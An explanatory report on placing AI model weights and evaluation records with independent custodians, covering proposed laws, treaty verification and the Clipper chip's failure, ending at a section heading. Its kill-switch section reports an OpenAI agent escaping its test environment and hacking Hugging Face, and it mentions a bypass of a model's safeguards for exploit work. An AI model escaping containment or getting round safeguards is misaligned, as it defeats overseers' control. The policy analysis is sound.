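# Third-Party Escrow of AI Model Weights and Evaluation Records

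## What is escrow of model weights and evaluation records?

Escrow is an arrangement in which one party deposits something valuable with an independent holder, who may release it only under conditions agreed beforehand. Home buyers use it for down payments, and companies use it for the source code of software they depend on. The developer of a very capable AI model could likewise deposit the model, or records of how it built and tested the model, with an independent body. If something went wrong, a regulator, court or accident investigator could then get access to the deposit, even if the developer had since altered the model, deleted it or gone out of business.

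An AI model makes an awkward deposit, though, because a copy kept as evidence is also a working copy of the model.

### What a developer would deposit

The kind of model that runs a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. To train the model, a developer starts with random weights and has computers adjust them repeatedly until the model performs well on a huge body of text and other data. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, also counts as weights the numbers saved midway through training and those of fine-tuned versions, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose. One product name can therefore refer to several related files.

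A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. Developers save many checkpoints during training and often keep changing a model after release, so the model that answered a user in March may not be the one offered under the same name in June. Anyone depositing a model therefore has to specify the checkpoint. The checkpoint is also only part of the system the user interacted with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, lists other parts that an auditor might need, including the developer's standing instructions to the model and, where a product combines several models, the rules that determine which model receives a question.

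A training log is the record of how the developer made the model: the data, code and settings, the amount of computing, and the results along the way. An evaluation record should show what the testers tried, on which checkpoint, by what method and with what result, in enough detail for somebody else to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues include the test questions, the scoring rules and the logs of the model's answers in this record. If a developer announces that its model solved 12 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the full record would show whether the testers allowed one attempt at each task or fifty, which greatly changes what the figure means.

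Weights and records differ in what they let their holder do. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how AI companies could protect their weights. It focused on weights because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who obtains the finished weights avoids those expenses and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan by which the weights combine. RAND then put the cost of computing power at under half a cent for about 750 words of text, and a skilled person might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The holder can then run the model with no monitoring by the developer, and can also train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

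Training logs and evaluation records, unlike weights, cannot be run as a model. A thief with a complete training log would still have to find the data and pay for the computing to train one. Records do contain secrets, such as training methods that would save a competitor months of work, test questions about biological weapons, or prompts that got past a model's safeguards. Leaking these would be serious, but the risk is more familiar, and a custodian used to confidential business papers would know roughly how to handle it. Depositing records can therefore be justified even if depositing weights is not.

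### How big the files are

The size of a model depends on how many weights it has and how many bits the computer uses for each, as Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts published models, explains in its guide to shrinking them. For a model with one trillion weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

Developers can fit more weights into the same space by using fewer bits for each. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3* in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Moonshot trained it to work with a four-bit format, which brings the total down to 1.4 terabytes plus some overhead. One copy on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 terabytes in 118 files.

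The cost of storage is a poor argument against escrow. A two-terabyte checkpoint fits on a portable drive, costs a few hundred dollars a year to store in the cloud, and takes just under half an hour to transfer over a connection of ten gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre. Storing a hundred such checkpoints would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, which is still very little compared with the cost of training.

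Files that are easy to store are also easy to copy, and copying leaves the original in place. RAND sees some advantage to the defender in the size of the files, since several terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice or block than a short document. This advantage holds where somebody monitors the network and limits what can leave it. Size offers less protection if an employee can connect a drive directly to the machine.

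### The three parties and the release condition

The depositor hands over the weights or records, the custodian holds them, and the beneficiary may eventually receive them. The release condition is the event or order that obliges the custodian to give access.

A hospital might keep its patient records in a program licensed from a small software firm. The hospital can use the program but has never seen its source code, the text that programmers edit to repair or change the program. If the firm went bankrupt, nobody could fix the next fault. The firm therefore deposits the source code with an escrow company, under a contract that requires the company to release it to the hospital if the firm becomes insolvent or stops maintaining the program. Until then, the hospital cannot see the code and the escrow company may not use it. The firm is the depositor, the escrow company is the custodian, and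 the hospital is the beneficiary. The release condition is the firm's insolvency or the end of maintenance.

In AI escrow, the depositor would be the developer. The custodian might be a public agency, a company or a non-profit, and the beneficiary might be a regulator, a court or a team investigating an accident. Most of these beneficiaries would want to examine the model, whereas the hospital wants to keep using its software. The custodian could therefore let investigators run their tests on machines it controls and leave with the results, without giving them a copy of the model.

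*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access to a model in terms of who gets it, which part of the model they can access, and what they may do with that part, such as sampling its answers, inspecting it or modifying it. The paper also treats deciding under what circumstances to grant access as part of governing it. Escrow is mostly a way to set those circumstances in advance and then take the decision away from the developer.

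### What escrow is often confused with

A developer makes a backup for its own use and can restore, overwrite or erase it at any time, even if the copy is stored on another company's servers. A depositor must not have that control over an escrow deposit, because the deposit would then be weak evidence.

A duty to preserve files is closer to escrow. A law, contract or public promise can bind the developer to keep its weights and records. For example, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The files stay with the developer, so an outsider who needs them must ask for them and have some reason to believe that the developer has produced the right ones. Unlike a preservation duty, escrow creates an extra copy that someone could steal, so it has to offer some further benefit to justify that risk.

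An auditor studies a company's activities, records and technology and reports whether the company's claims are true, and may work entirely on the company's premises without taking any files away. A custodian, by contrast, holds the files but can know almost nothing about what they contain. The two can work together, since an auditor could confirm that a deposit is genuine, and a deposit could give a later auditor something to examine.

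Access through an interface lets an outsider send questions to a model and read the answers while the developer keeps the weights. More elaborate versions protect secrets on both sides. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of one such system by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The system was designed to hide the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's weights from the institute. The partners used a public biology dataset and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as stand-ins, so the trial is evidence about the method but provides little evidence about frontier models, the most capable of their time. It suggests that a willing developer can allow a serious test without depositing its weights. However, the institute would have had nothing to examine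 if the developer had later deleted the model.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no longer a release condition. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 for others to download, modify and run on their own machines. No one can recall those copies. A custodian might still usefully keep a dated copy of a published model to help identify versions later, but it would not need to keep the weights secret.

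### Four technical terms

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. One common method produces a 64-character hash whether the file holds a sentence or two terabytes, and changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

An encryption key is a short string of random digits used to scramble a file and later restore it. An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without the key, so a custodian can store the copy while someone else holds the key and decides who may use the weights.

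An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Encrypted data can go in, and the processor decrypts it only inside, where even the machine's operator should be unable to read it.

Attestation is a signed record, produced by hardware, of the code and data it is running. It lets a remote party check that a machine is a real enclave running the agreed program before sending it a key or a file. The check is reliable only if the chip is secure and its manufacturer can be trusted.

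### Three forms of deposit

The simplest deposit consists of readable weights, which the custodian can open without anyone's help and check by running the model. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing language models on confidential questions, includes an arrangement of this type, in which a trusted third party receives both the model and the questions in readable form and runs the test. Both sides then depend on that party to keep their secrets. Anyone who breaks into the custodian's systems or bribes an employee with access can also get the model.

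Encrypting the weights and keeping the key elsewhere reduces that danger. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) applies the idea to a model that matches buy and sell orders in a financial market. The encrypted weights are kept in storage, and each member of a committee holds a share of the key, so no member can unlock the file alone. When somebody disputes a decision, the committee runs the model again on the same input and signs a statement of whether the result agrees. The paper acknowledges that the committee itself must still be trustworthy. In *TRUCE*, the developer encrypts the weights so that only an enclave can unlock them. With either approach, losing the key means losing the deposit, and an outsider can't tell an encrypted model from an encrypted file of random numbers.

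In the third form, the custodian receives only a hash, and the file stays with the developer. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data. The trust would give the hash of the approved weights to the company that rents computers to the developer, and that company would compare it with the hash of the weights the developer wants to deploy. As the proposal admits, this safeguard fails if the developer runs the model on its own machines. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) goes further. The developer publishes commitments for both the weights and the training data. A commitment is related to a hash, and it fixes the contents of a file while hiding them. The developer also publishes a mathematical proof that training on that data produced those weights, without revealing the data or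 the weights.

Storing a hash adds almost no risk of theft and costs very little. But a hash can only confirm a file that someone still has. If the developer deletes the weights, the custodian can't recover them from the 64-character hash, so holding only a hash is closer to notarization than to full escrow.

### Four tests for a deposit

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats access to AI systems, verification of claims about them, and security against theft or tampering as separate abilities, and warns that wide access can conflict with security. An escrow scheme needs all three at once, but it also needs to keep people out for most of the time it operates.

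A deposit may not contain what it should. A developer could hand over an older checkpoint, by mistake or on purpose, or leave out the software needed to run the weights.

A deposit can be stolen, or it can become unrecoverable if a disk fails or a key is lost. Readable weights are the most exposed to theft, and a hash is the least exposed.

Escrowed material may be hard to open when it is due for release. The developer may go to court to delay release, the custodian may have closed, or the people with the key may not answer. If only a hash was deposited, the material can be released only if the developer still has the file and is willing, or can be forced, to produce it.

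Does the escrow stay closed unless the release condition is met? This question concerns people with a legitimate role in the scheme who might exceed it, such as a custodian curious about a valuable model, or a government that helped write the release condition and later finds it too narrow.

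## What have people proposed, and what would a deposit add?

Lawmakers, researchers and one leading developer have proposed arrangements that require someone to keep a model's weights or hand them over. These arrangements serve different purposes, such as testing a model before release or checking that another country is complying with a treaty, and the value of a deposit depends on the purpose. In each case, the alternative to a deposit is to leave the files with the developer and require it to produce them.

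### Government testing before release

The most direct demand for weights is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing only the largest developers can afford. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme for these systems. Their developers would have to take part and give the Secretary of Energy, "on request, materials and information necessary to carry out the program". This "may include" the system's code, its training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

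The bill has no rules on where the department would store the weights, who could copy them, or when it would have to return or delete them. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not specify what would then happen to any weights the department still had. The department would be both custodian and beneficiary, and its own request would be the only release condition. The scheme is therefore compulsory disclosure rather than escrow, which would need someone else to hold the weights and a rule about when the department could use them.

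An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The author's main regret about the bill's domestic reach was that developers need not disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally. The bill may give the Secretary slightly more room to require early disclosure, since its definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to begin a training run.

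Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. Access would include the weights and the configuration files, runtimes or software libraries needed to run them. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day, but a developer that missed the deadline could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model within seven days and giving the agency access.

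*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, compares this bill with existing practice. Under an executive order from June 2026, developers may offer their models for government cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. Warner's bill would make access compulsory, but developers could still release a model whatever the tests found, and could ignore the agency's security advice. The firm also notes that the bill does not explain what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days.

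"Access" could mean that the NSA receives a copy or that it works on a machine the developer controls. King & Spalding advised companies to prepare for a secure transfer, so the firm evidently expects developers to send copies. The bill would also open a secure test facility to companies that run critical infrastructure, their software suppliers, outside researchers and other federal agencies. The section that creates these duties limits what researchers may publish, to protect secrets. It has no terms on how long the NSA may keep the weights or whether the agency may use them for its own work.

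Testers have good reasons to want the weights themselves. Warner's definition of a frontier model includes one that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, and a tester who can only send questions to a model cannot find out what it would do after further training. An agency that runs the model on its own machines can also use classified tests without showing them to the developer. These are reasons to give testers access for a few weeks, but not to let anyone keep a copy afterwards.

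A deposited copy could help investigators after an accident. Suppose the NSA tests a model in March, the developer updates it four times, and in October it contributes to a serious accident. Investigators would want to know whether the testers missed a fault in the March version or an update introduced it. They would need the March checkpoint to find out, but neither S. 2938 nor the access section of Warner's bill requires the developer to keep it. A sealed copy deposited when the tests ended would let them check. Requiring the developer to keep every tested checkpoint, with its hash on file at the agency, could serve the same purpose, so for this purpose a deposit mainly guards against a developer that breaks the rule or goes out of business.

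More recent bills rely less on advice and more on permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were before Congress in early December 2026: a draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, which the article describes as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

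A regulator can refuse to approve a model without storing it. But once release depends on approval, somebody has to check that the model on sale is the one the regulator approved. A hash of the approved weights would be enough for that, provided the regulator can also inspect the machines that run the model. A full deposit is useful only if the regulator wants to test the approved version again and the developer cannot supply it.

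### Shutting a model down after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company that received an order would have to "preserve the model weights and telemetry", where telemetry is the data a system automatically records about its own operation. The department would then check compliance by audit or inspection.

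Under this bill the files stay with the company, but few companies would delete a model, because they could be fined up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules. The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so for the smallest of them the fine could be nearly fifteen times that daily revenue.

The bill protects evidence less well in the days before an order. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and would have to preserve evidence only once the order arrived. In the meantime, engineers trying to fix the fault might replace the model or overwrite its logs without meaning to hide anything. A copy deposited before the incident would still show what the model was like at the time, but it would contain no telemetry from the incident, which the system produces only while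 running. Investigators who need that telemetry would still depend on the company for it, unless the company also had to save its logs from the moment it noticed the problem.

A case from the same month shows why it is hard to choose when to require a deposit. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with another the company had not yet released. A rule requiring deposits at public release would not have covered the unreleased model.

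The Kill Switch bill might not have covered this case either. Its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, although a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to outsiders, so it is unclear whether it applies to an unreleased model. A deposit rule meant for accident investigations would therefore have to include models in internal use, and developers have many more of these than released models.

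### Checking an international agreement

Countries that agree to limit AI development have more reason to distrust one another than a regulator has to distrust a domestic company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors of both countries, and a technical body would monitor them.

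The draft protects training data and code more carefully than weights. Before a run begins, a country would have to show all its training data and code to staff of the technical body (CTB), but under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site. For weights, the country must "provide checkpoints of the model to the CTB upon request", including the finished model. The draft commits the CTB to "robust security practices" and leaves the first details of monitoring to an annex.

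This seems backwards, because a thief can run stolen weights but not stolen training data. The cap on training is a partial defence, since a model trained from scratch under the treaty could use at most a hundredth of the computing at which S. 2938 begins to apply and would probably be well behind the frontier.

The cap still leaves room to improve older frontier models. The treaty treats further training of an older model as a separate run and allows up to 10²³ operations for it. If a country used 5 × 10²² operations to improve a frontier model it had built before the treaty, the run would be legal and subject to monitoring, and the technical body could ask for the resulting model. The body could therefore collect some of the most capable models in the world, and it would answer to a council on which the United States and China each have a veto.

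In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a way for countries to check each other without handing over model weights. While one country's data centre trains or runs a model, it produces commitments to the code and weights, and the other country receives only these commitments. Later, the first country brings the files to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together, and neither country can read what is inside. The machines there confirm that the files match the commitments, run the agreed checks and release only the results.

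The first country has to keep its files from the commitment until the check. If it cannot produce them, the other country can treat that as a breach, which is useful if it mostly wants to know whether to trust the first country. A deposit therefore adds less here than in an accident investigation, where a missing model leaves the cause unknown and a penalty does not bring the model back. A deposit would still protect an honest country that lost its files in a fire and could not prove it.

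Much of this system does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that countries cannot currently verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. The neutral data centre must also be secure against the intelligence services of the countries that built it.

An earlier MIRI paper, described in the institute's *Summary*, suggests that data centres log what their chips do and that inspectors re-run a fraction of this work on hardware both sides trust. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. To re-run one hour of a training run, however, the inspectors also need the data and code for that hour and the checkpoint from which it started.

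Keeping all those checkpoints would be a much larger task than keeping a finished model. For a run of 90 days with a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour:

90 days × 24 checkpoints × 2 terabytes = 4,320 terabytes

Sending that much over the ten-gigabit connection mentioned earlier would take 40 days. It would actually take longer, because resuming a training run exactly also requires temporary values that the training program keeps alongside the weights. It makes more sense to leave a run's history where it is and give the other side hashes of the checkpoints. Inspectors can then pick a few checkpoints at random and ask to see them.

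### Keeping a service running

People who rely on a model every day may worry that it will disappear. Two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became unavailable in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department placed export controls on them. Roll Call reported that, according to Anthropic, the government had learned of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and having the model identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

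A foreign government might want a copy of such a model on its own soil, held by a custodian who would release it if the service stopped. This would be escrow in the full sense, similar to the hospital's arrangement for its patient records program. No government or company seems to have publicly proposed it in response to the June suspension. It is also unclear whether Washington would allow it. In October the Trump administration had still not published its framework for approving AI models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

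Even with permission, someone holding a file of weights would need much more to run a working service. The hospital already has its program running, but users of Fable 5 have nothing installed, because the model runs in data centres that Anthropic owns or rents.

The two-terabyte model from the previous section would need 25 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to load one copy. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 25 would cost nearly $800,000. One copy can serve many people at once, but a country's businesses and public offices would need many copies. The custodian would have to own the chips already or have a firm claim on someone else's. Keeping chips idle for years in case of a suspension would be expensive, but a government that used them for other work would have to decide what to switch off in an emergency.

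The custodian would also need the software that runs the model efficiently across all those chips, and engineers who know that software. Warner's bill partly accounts for this by listing configuration files, runtimes and software libraries along with the weights, but depositing them would not give the custodian the developer's staff.

A deposited model also stays as it was on the day of the deposit, while the developer keeps repairing the version it sells. The June suspension was due to a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. A copy deposited at release would have had the same weakness, and a custodian who put it into service would have been offering the public the model that the government was worried about. Some safeguards are separate from the weights, such as programs that watch for misuse, and somebody would have to run those as well.

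The legal obstacle may be the hardest. If the US government forbids foreigners to use a model, it is unlikely to let a foreign custodian release the weights to them. Sending the copy abroad beforehand does not solve this, since US export rules generally continue to apply to American products after they leave the country. The custodian would also need a licence from the developer to run the model for others. A foreign government could run the model anyway, but it would be taking the developer's property and defying the United States to end an interruption that in this case lasted less than a month.

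A deposit would be more useful if the developer went bankrupt, because no government order would block its use, the interruption would be permanent, and a court might welcome a plan that kept customers supplied. It would still work only if a data centre, a team of engineers and a licence were ready in advance. Customers would then in effect be paying for a standby service, with the deposit as one part of it.

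Most users have cheaper ways to protect themselves. They can design their systems to switch to a competitor's model, at some loss of quality. The Kill Switch bill would have the department consider a similar measure, moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the same model. A user who mainly fears U.S. government orders can download a model with published weights, such as Kimi K3, and run it without anyone's permission. It may be less capable than the model it replaces, but the user can test the whole arrangement before an emergency.

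### Keeping retired models

Developers regularly withdraw old models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve its released models and any models it put to significant internal use from then on, according to the announcement quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Storing models is cheap, but Anthropic said it has to retire them because the cost of keeping them available to the public rises roughly in line with their number.

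Anthropic's promise is already valuable. It covers internal models, which a rule tied to public release would miss, and it creates no new copy to steal. A historian of AI, or an investigator studying something a model did two years earlier, could at least ask Anthropic to run the old version again.

Anthropic's promise to keep its model weights is guaranteed only for the company's lifetime. If Anthropic failed, the weights would be among its most valuable assets, and whoever took them over might sell the newest models and erase the rest. The company could also change its mind while still in business, and it is not obvious who could stop it. A technical proof that the developer still has a particular file would let outsiders check the promise without a second copy, but only while the company existed. A custodian with its own funding could keep holding the files after the company was gone.

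Retired models are also safer to deposit than current ones. Much of the harm a thief could do with a stolen model, and most of its commercial value, depends on the model being better than those anyone can download for free. That advantage shrinks as published models improve. A custodian that received each model three years after its retirement would therefore be a much less attractive target than one holding this year's best model. It would still have to guard the weights, because they may reveal methods the developer still uses and because some abilities remain dangerous. However, a deposit made so late would not help anyone investigating an accident in the model's first year.

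### Which of these are escrow?

Most of these arrangements lack an independent holder, a release condition fixed beforehand, or both.

| Arrangement | Who would hold the weights | What would give others access | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The Department of Energy, which also tests them | The department's own request | Compulsory disclosure |
| S. 5061 | The developer, and the NSA if it receives a copy | A planned release | Compulsory access |
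| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer | A government audit after a shutdown order | A duty to preserve |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | The developer, and the technical body for checkpoints it requests | The technical body's own request | Compulsory disclosure |
| Neutral data centre of Harack and colleagues | The developer, except during checks | Checks agreed beforehand, which release only results | Close to escrow |
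| Anthropic's commitment | Anthropic | Anthropic's decision | A promise to preserve |

The neutral data centre comes closest to escrow, because neither country can read what goes into it and both have agreed on what may come out. It would be true escrow if the weights stayed locked there between checks. S. 2938 could also become an escrow law with fairly modest changes. Congress would have to name a custodian outside the Department of Energy, require a deposit at a set time, and list the events that would allow the department to open the deposit.

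No frontier developer is publicly known to have placed a leading model's weights with an independent custodian, so there is no record of how one would respond if a government pressed it for early access or a developer sued to stop a release. The closest evidence comes from people who held other kinds of secrets.

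## Why did the Clipper chip's key escrow fail, and how far does the comparison hold?

The best-known attempt to put digital secrets in escrow was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in April 1993. Two federal agencies would hold the keys to every chip and release them to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. The government had given up on the plan by the end of the decade. It failed for several reasons, only some of which would also apply to model weights.

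### How the scheme worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted the call. Matt Blaze, who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Officials worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement that would let police decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government promised to buy many of the new devices. The government could also press other manufacturers to adopt key escrow, because it classed encryption products as munitions, which needed an export licence, and offered much easier terms for products with key escrow.

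The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), issued by the US standards agency NIST, made the design official, but its use was voluntary. It required proof of legal authority to tap a device before that device's key could be released. Buyers deposited nothing, because the escrow agencies received the keys before the phones went on sale.

When two people began a secure call, their devices agreed on a session key, a string of 80 bits used for that call only. The sending chip then transmitted a block of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which had three parts:

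| Part of the field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits | Told police which key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the chip's own "unit key" | 80 bits | Let police unlock the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Let the receiving chip detect a damaged or altered field |

The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" shared by all compatible devices. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a field with a correct checksum, which was meant to force anyone using the cipher to send one.

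Police who tapped a call recorded both the field and the scrambled conversation. They opened the field's outer layer with the family key, read the serial number and sent it to the two escrow agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, with a certificate of their legal authority. Each agency held one of the two shares needed to rebuild the unit key. That key unlocked the session key, which unlocked the conversation.

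The shares combined by an operation called exclusive-or. It compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With a key of four bits instead of 80:

First agency's share: 0110
Second agency's share: 1101
Unit key: 1011

Somebody who stole only the share 0110 would learn nothing about the key, because the other share could be any of the sixteen four-bit strings, and each would give a different key.

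The agencies took their job seriously. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes the procedures as of mid-1994. Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. Officers from both agencies had to be present while a machine programmed the chips. They carried the shares away on floppy disks in tamper-evident packages and stored them in safes that no one person could open. To release a key, two officers from each agency would take disks by hand to the police monitoring site. Police had to erase the key when the wiretap order expired and send the agencies a confirmation. If none arrived, the agencies would alert the Justice Department. But the agencies had not yet released a working key, and the article does not estimate how well the safeguards would hold up.

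### How to forge an access field

The NSA gave Blaze prototype cards that plugged into a computer and encrypted e-mail and files using a more advanced relative of the Clipper chip. It also agreed that he could publish what he found. He wanted to know how the chips forced people to send a genuine access field, and *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that they enforced this requirement rather weakly.

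The receiving chip had the session key, which both sides of a call share, and the family key. It did not have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it could not verify those parts of the field and could check only the checksum. In Blaze's tests, the checksum stopped simple attacks, such as reusing a field from an earlier session or changing a single bit.

But a 16-bit checksum has only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. If a sender made up 128 bits at random, there was a 1 in 65,536 chance that they would pass. The sender's own card would test one guess after another, at 38 milliseconds each:

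65,536 tries × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes on average

The resulting field passed the receiving chip's check, but the serial number and encrypted session key inside it were random bits, useless to the police. The sender could still use the NSA's cipher to communicate with people whose devices were unmodified.

Blaze acknowledged that a 42-minute delay made the attack impractical for phone calls, but it mattered much less for e-mail, faxes and stored files. He built a working version for encrypted files. Sixty cards working in parallel could cut the search to under 45 seconds. Two people who both wanted to evade the police did not need to search at all, because the receiver's device could generate and load its own field without the sender transmitting one.

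NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* appeared on 2 June 1994 and quoted an earlier draft of Blaze's paper, in which the search took 28 minutes. NIST correctly pointed out that the method did not help anyone read a user's messages. It also argued that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would find it easier to use a different device or encrypt their messages a second time.

Ferguson (1994), *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, forwarded a longer NIST fact sheet to a mailing list. The fact sheet explained why the checksum was so short. Manufacturers had at first opposed any checksum because a transmission error in the field could block a call, but they agreed to one if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The designers had meanwhile lengthened the serial number from 25 bits to 32 to make room for several manufacturers, which left 16 bits for the checksum. According to the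 fact sheet, the NSA had understood this kind of attack when it designed the chip and was already adding safeguards to later cards. Denning and Smid mention one of them, a counter that could pause or lock a card after too many bad fields.

NIST's reply is a better defense of the chip than of the policy, because if criminals could easily encrypt calls some other way, the escrow system would mostly hold the keys of people who had no reason to avoid it.

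### Why hardly anyone bought it

Only AT&T ever made a full product with the escrow system. Its device cost over $1,000, while ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt data in software for almost nothing. Private buyers would have had to pay extra for special hardware that also gave the government a way to decrypt their communications.

Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end of key escrow, but that the cost of the hardware and the danger of a growing database of keys would have caused it to fail anyway. He has more reason than most people to credit his own paper, so his doubts carry some weight.

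The government tried again with schemes it called key recovery, in which private companies could hold the keys. It abandoned the effort in 2000 under pressure from industry and the European Union, and let companies export ordinary products with strong encryption without a special licence.

Officials had also overestimated the need for escrow. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40 percent of wiretaps would be intelligible. But official figures cited by Blaze show that in 2010 police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of them. Investigators had learned to target the computers at either end of a conversation, where the unencrypted text or the keys were usually available.

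### The cryptographers' objections

In 1997 a group of cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, considered whether any system of this kind could be made safe. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) is the second edition of their report. They argue from their experience of building and breaking security systems, and deliberately do not consider the benefits to the police.

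"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" argues that any recovery system creates a new path to the secret, outside its owner's control. The people who run the system may abuse it out of greed or conviction, or because they are being blackmailed. The keys are also stored together, so a single theft could expose many people. Splitting the keys helps, but it at least doubles the custodians' costs.

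The report traces most of the extra risk and expense to three government demands that ordinary users did not share. Access had to be covert, so key owners, who had the strongest interest in noticing misuse, could not help guard their keys. It had to be universal, which meant covering hundreds of billions of session keys and handling possible requests from more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. It also had to be fast. US rules called for an answer within two hours, day or night, during which the custodian would have to confirm that the officer and the court order were genuine, find the right key, send it securely and record what it had done.

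The authors objected much less to small systems. They wrote that "it is not difficult to design and implement small-scale systems" that recover keys, and suggested that a business might sensibly leave its spare keys in a bank's safe deposit box. They thought it far harder to stop a large system from leaking.

Most of the group reunited when the FBI's director and the British prime minister asked for access to encrypted messages and phones. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) found that the damage would now be greater, partly because good practice had changed. Many services had begun to delete each key immediately after use, so a thief who broke in later could not read earlier messages. Guaranteed access would reverse that practice. The need for fast access would also make it impractical to store keys offline or split them among several holders, as engineers would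 normally do with secrets this valuable.

The 2015 report also named jurisdiction as perhaps the greatest obstacle. If one government obtained access, others would ask for it too, and somebody would have to decide which to trust.

### The Salt Typhoon break-ins

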